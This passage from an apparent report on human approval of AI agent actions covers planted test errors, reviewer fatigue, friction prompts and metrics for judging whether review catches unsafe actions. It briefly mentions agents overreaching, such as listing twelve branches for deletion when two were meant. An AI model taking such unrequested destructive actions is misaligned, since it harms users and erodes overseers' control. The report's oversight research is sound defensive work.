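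The group that examined assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the "what if" group accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions, so the experiment doesn't establish that either kind of question is better than none. With only 45 to 60 people in each group, it could have missed a moderate benefit. The participants were reviewing writing, where a mistake does no damage until somebody uses the text.

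Asking users what they expect before showing them the agent's plan could work well when the agent has misunderstood what they wanted. Suppose a developer has told an agent to delete old branches. Before showing the agent's list, the software asks her which branches she expects to lose. She types two names, but the agent's list has twelve. She would almost certainly notice the difference, and the software could point it out anyway. Automated reviewers often misjudge whether a user has agreed to an action like this. The method is less suited to diagnosing an unknown fault, because the engineer can't say beforehand what the repair should be. Nobody appears to have tested the idea on permission prompts.

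### Planted errors, rest and practice

Airports add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage to test whether screeners notice them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' work in the same way. If a reviewer misses one, the company could give her a break, move her to another task or retrain her.

Planted errors might also help reviewers catch real ones, because people find a larger share of targets when targets are more common. Planting them continuously also avoids the bias of a one-off test, because reviewers then always face the higher rate. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 requests an hour and one in 50 is a harmless imitation of a dangerous command. She would get about three imitations a day, which adds 2% to her work. After six or seven weeks she would have answered 100, enough for a useful estimate of her catch rate. The benefit would disappear if she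 learned to recognise the imitations, so someone would have to keep writing convincing new ones. Anthropic's test can't show whether regular planting improves performance, because each tester was given only one planted command.

Most of the evidence that rest helps comes from other kinds of monitoring, such as Mackworth's experiment, in which half an hour's rest restored performance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks. But a reviewer who rotates onto a new project doesn't know which folder holds the only copy of something. A company can avoid this by keeping people on the same project and having them alternate between reviewing the agent's code and writing their own. Writing code would also give them the practice without AI that Mitchell and colleagues recommend to preserve skill. Half a day of practice a week would take a tenth of each reviewer's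 time, and no trial shows how much skill it would preserve.

Mitchell and colleagues also want a reviewer who doesn't benefit from an approval. This conflicts with the need for context, because the developer who requested the work usually knows best what she meant. One answer is to ask her whether the action matches her request and ask someone else whether it is dangerous.

The table sorts the remedies into six groups from Mitchell and colleagues, who describe two of the measures in the monitoring group as their own new proposals.

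| Group | Examples | Evidence from people reviewing AI agents or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Recording a decision first; questions about assumptions | Ghosh and colleagues found no significant gain over asking no questions |
| Choosing what people review, and how | Automated pre-checks; grouped changes; clearer screens | More information reduced unsafe approvals in Hossain and colleagues' study; fewer prompts did not in Yan's |
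| Monitoring the reviewers | Planted errors; trends in reviewing time and refusals | Anthropic measured a catch rate; no known test of whether monitoring improves it |
| Training | Work without AI; learning which errors to expect | Proposal |
| Workload | Breaks; rotation; shifts | Proposal, with support from other monitoring tasks |
| Roles | Expert reviewers; no targets that reward quick approval | Proposal |

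### When people switch the better check off

A demanding check only helps people who leave it on. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers rated the two most informative screens much more demanding than the plain prompt. Ghosh and colleagues report that in the 2021 experiment, the kinds of forcing that worked best were often the ones people found frustrating or complex. Many Claude Code users have already written rules to avoid even its ordinary prompts.

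Suppose a plain prompt stops 45% of unsafe actions and everyone keeps it on, while a more informative but more demanding prompt stops 76%. If more than about 41% of users switch the demanding prompt off, and nothing replaces it, the plain one stops more unsafe actions. A company can forbid employees to switch the prompt off, but they may then click through it without reading it. The demanding prompt makes more sense for a few irreversible actions, where people can see why it is there, with software handling the rest.

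Users' impressions of a review design are also a poor guide to how well it works. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although the people who answered them accepted more faulty work than the other participants did. In Yan's study, people felt about equally in control with every system, including the one that let the most overreach through.

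### How a company can tell whether its review works

The most direct measure is how often reviewers catch planted errors. To interpret it, the company also needs to know how often the same reviewers refuse harmless requests and what share of risky actions reaches a reviewer.

Time per decision is much easier to collect, because the software can record it automatically. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work is more complex. Somebody who approves a 300-line change in four seconds hasn't read it. But a long review may not be a good one. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent longer on the full log than on the summary, yet approved more unsafe requests when using the log.

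A falling refusal rate may mean that the reviewer is getting tired or that the agent is getting better. The company can tell which by planting errors of constant difficulty and tracking how many the reviewer catches. It could also record whether reviewers open more files when the stakes are higher, and check whether they understood what they approved. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the share of correct answers to questions about the request rose from 57.1% with the shortest description to 81.7% with the summary.

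These measures become less reliable once managers use them as targets. If a manager rewards longer reviews, a reviewer can leave a prompt open without reading it. If a manager counts refusals, a reviewer can refuse harmless requests. Reporting results only for whole teams reduces this temptation and the surveillance that Mitchell and colleagues worry about, while still giving the company enough information to decide whether to keep the approval gate.

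A company can test a redesign by randomly giving reviewers the old screen or the new one and planting the same errors in both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 45% to 76%, it needs about 40 planted errors per screen. To detect a rise from 68% to 76%, roughly the difference in catch rates between Hossain and colleagues' log and their summary, it needs about 460 per screen. It would need somewhat more in both cases if each reviewer handled several of the planted errors.
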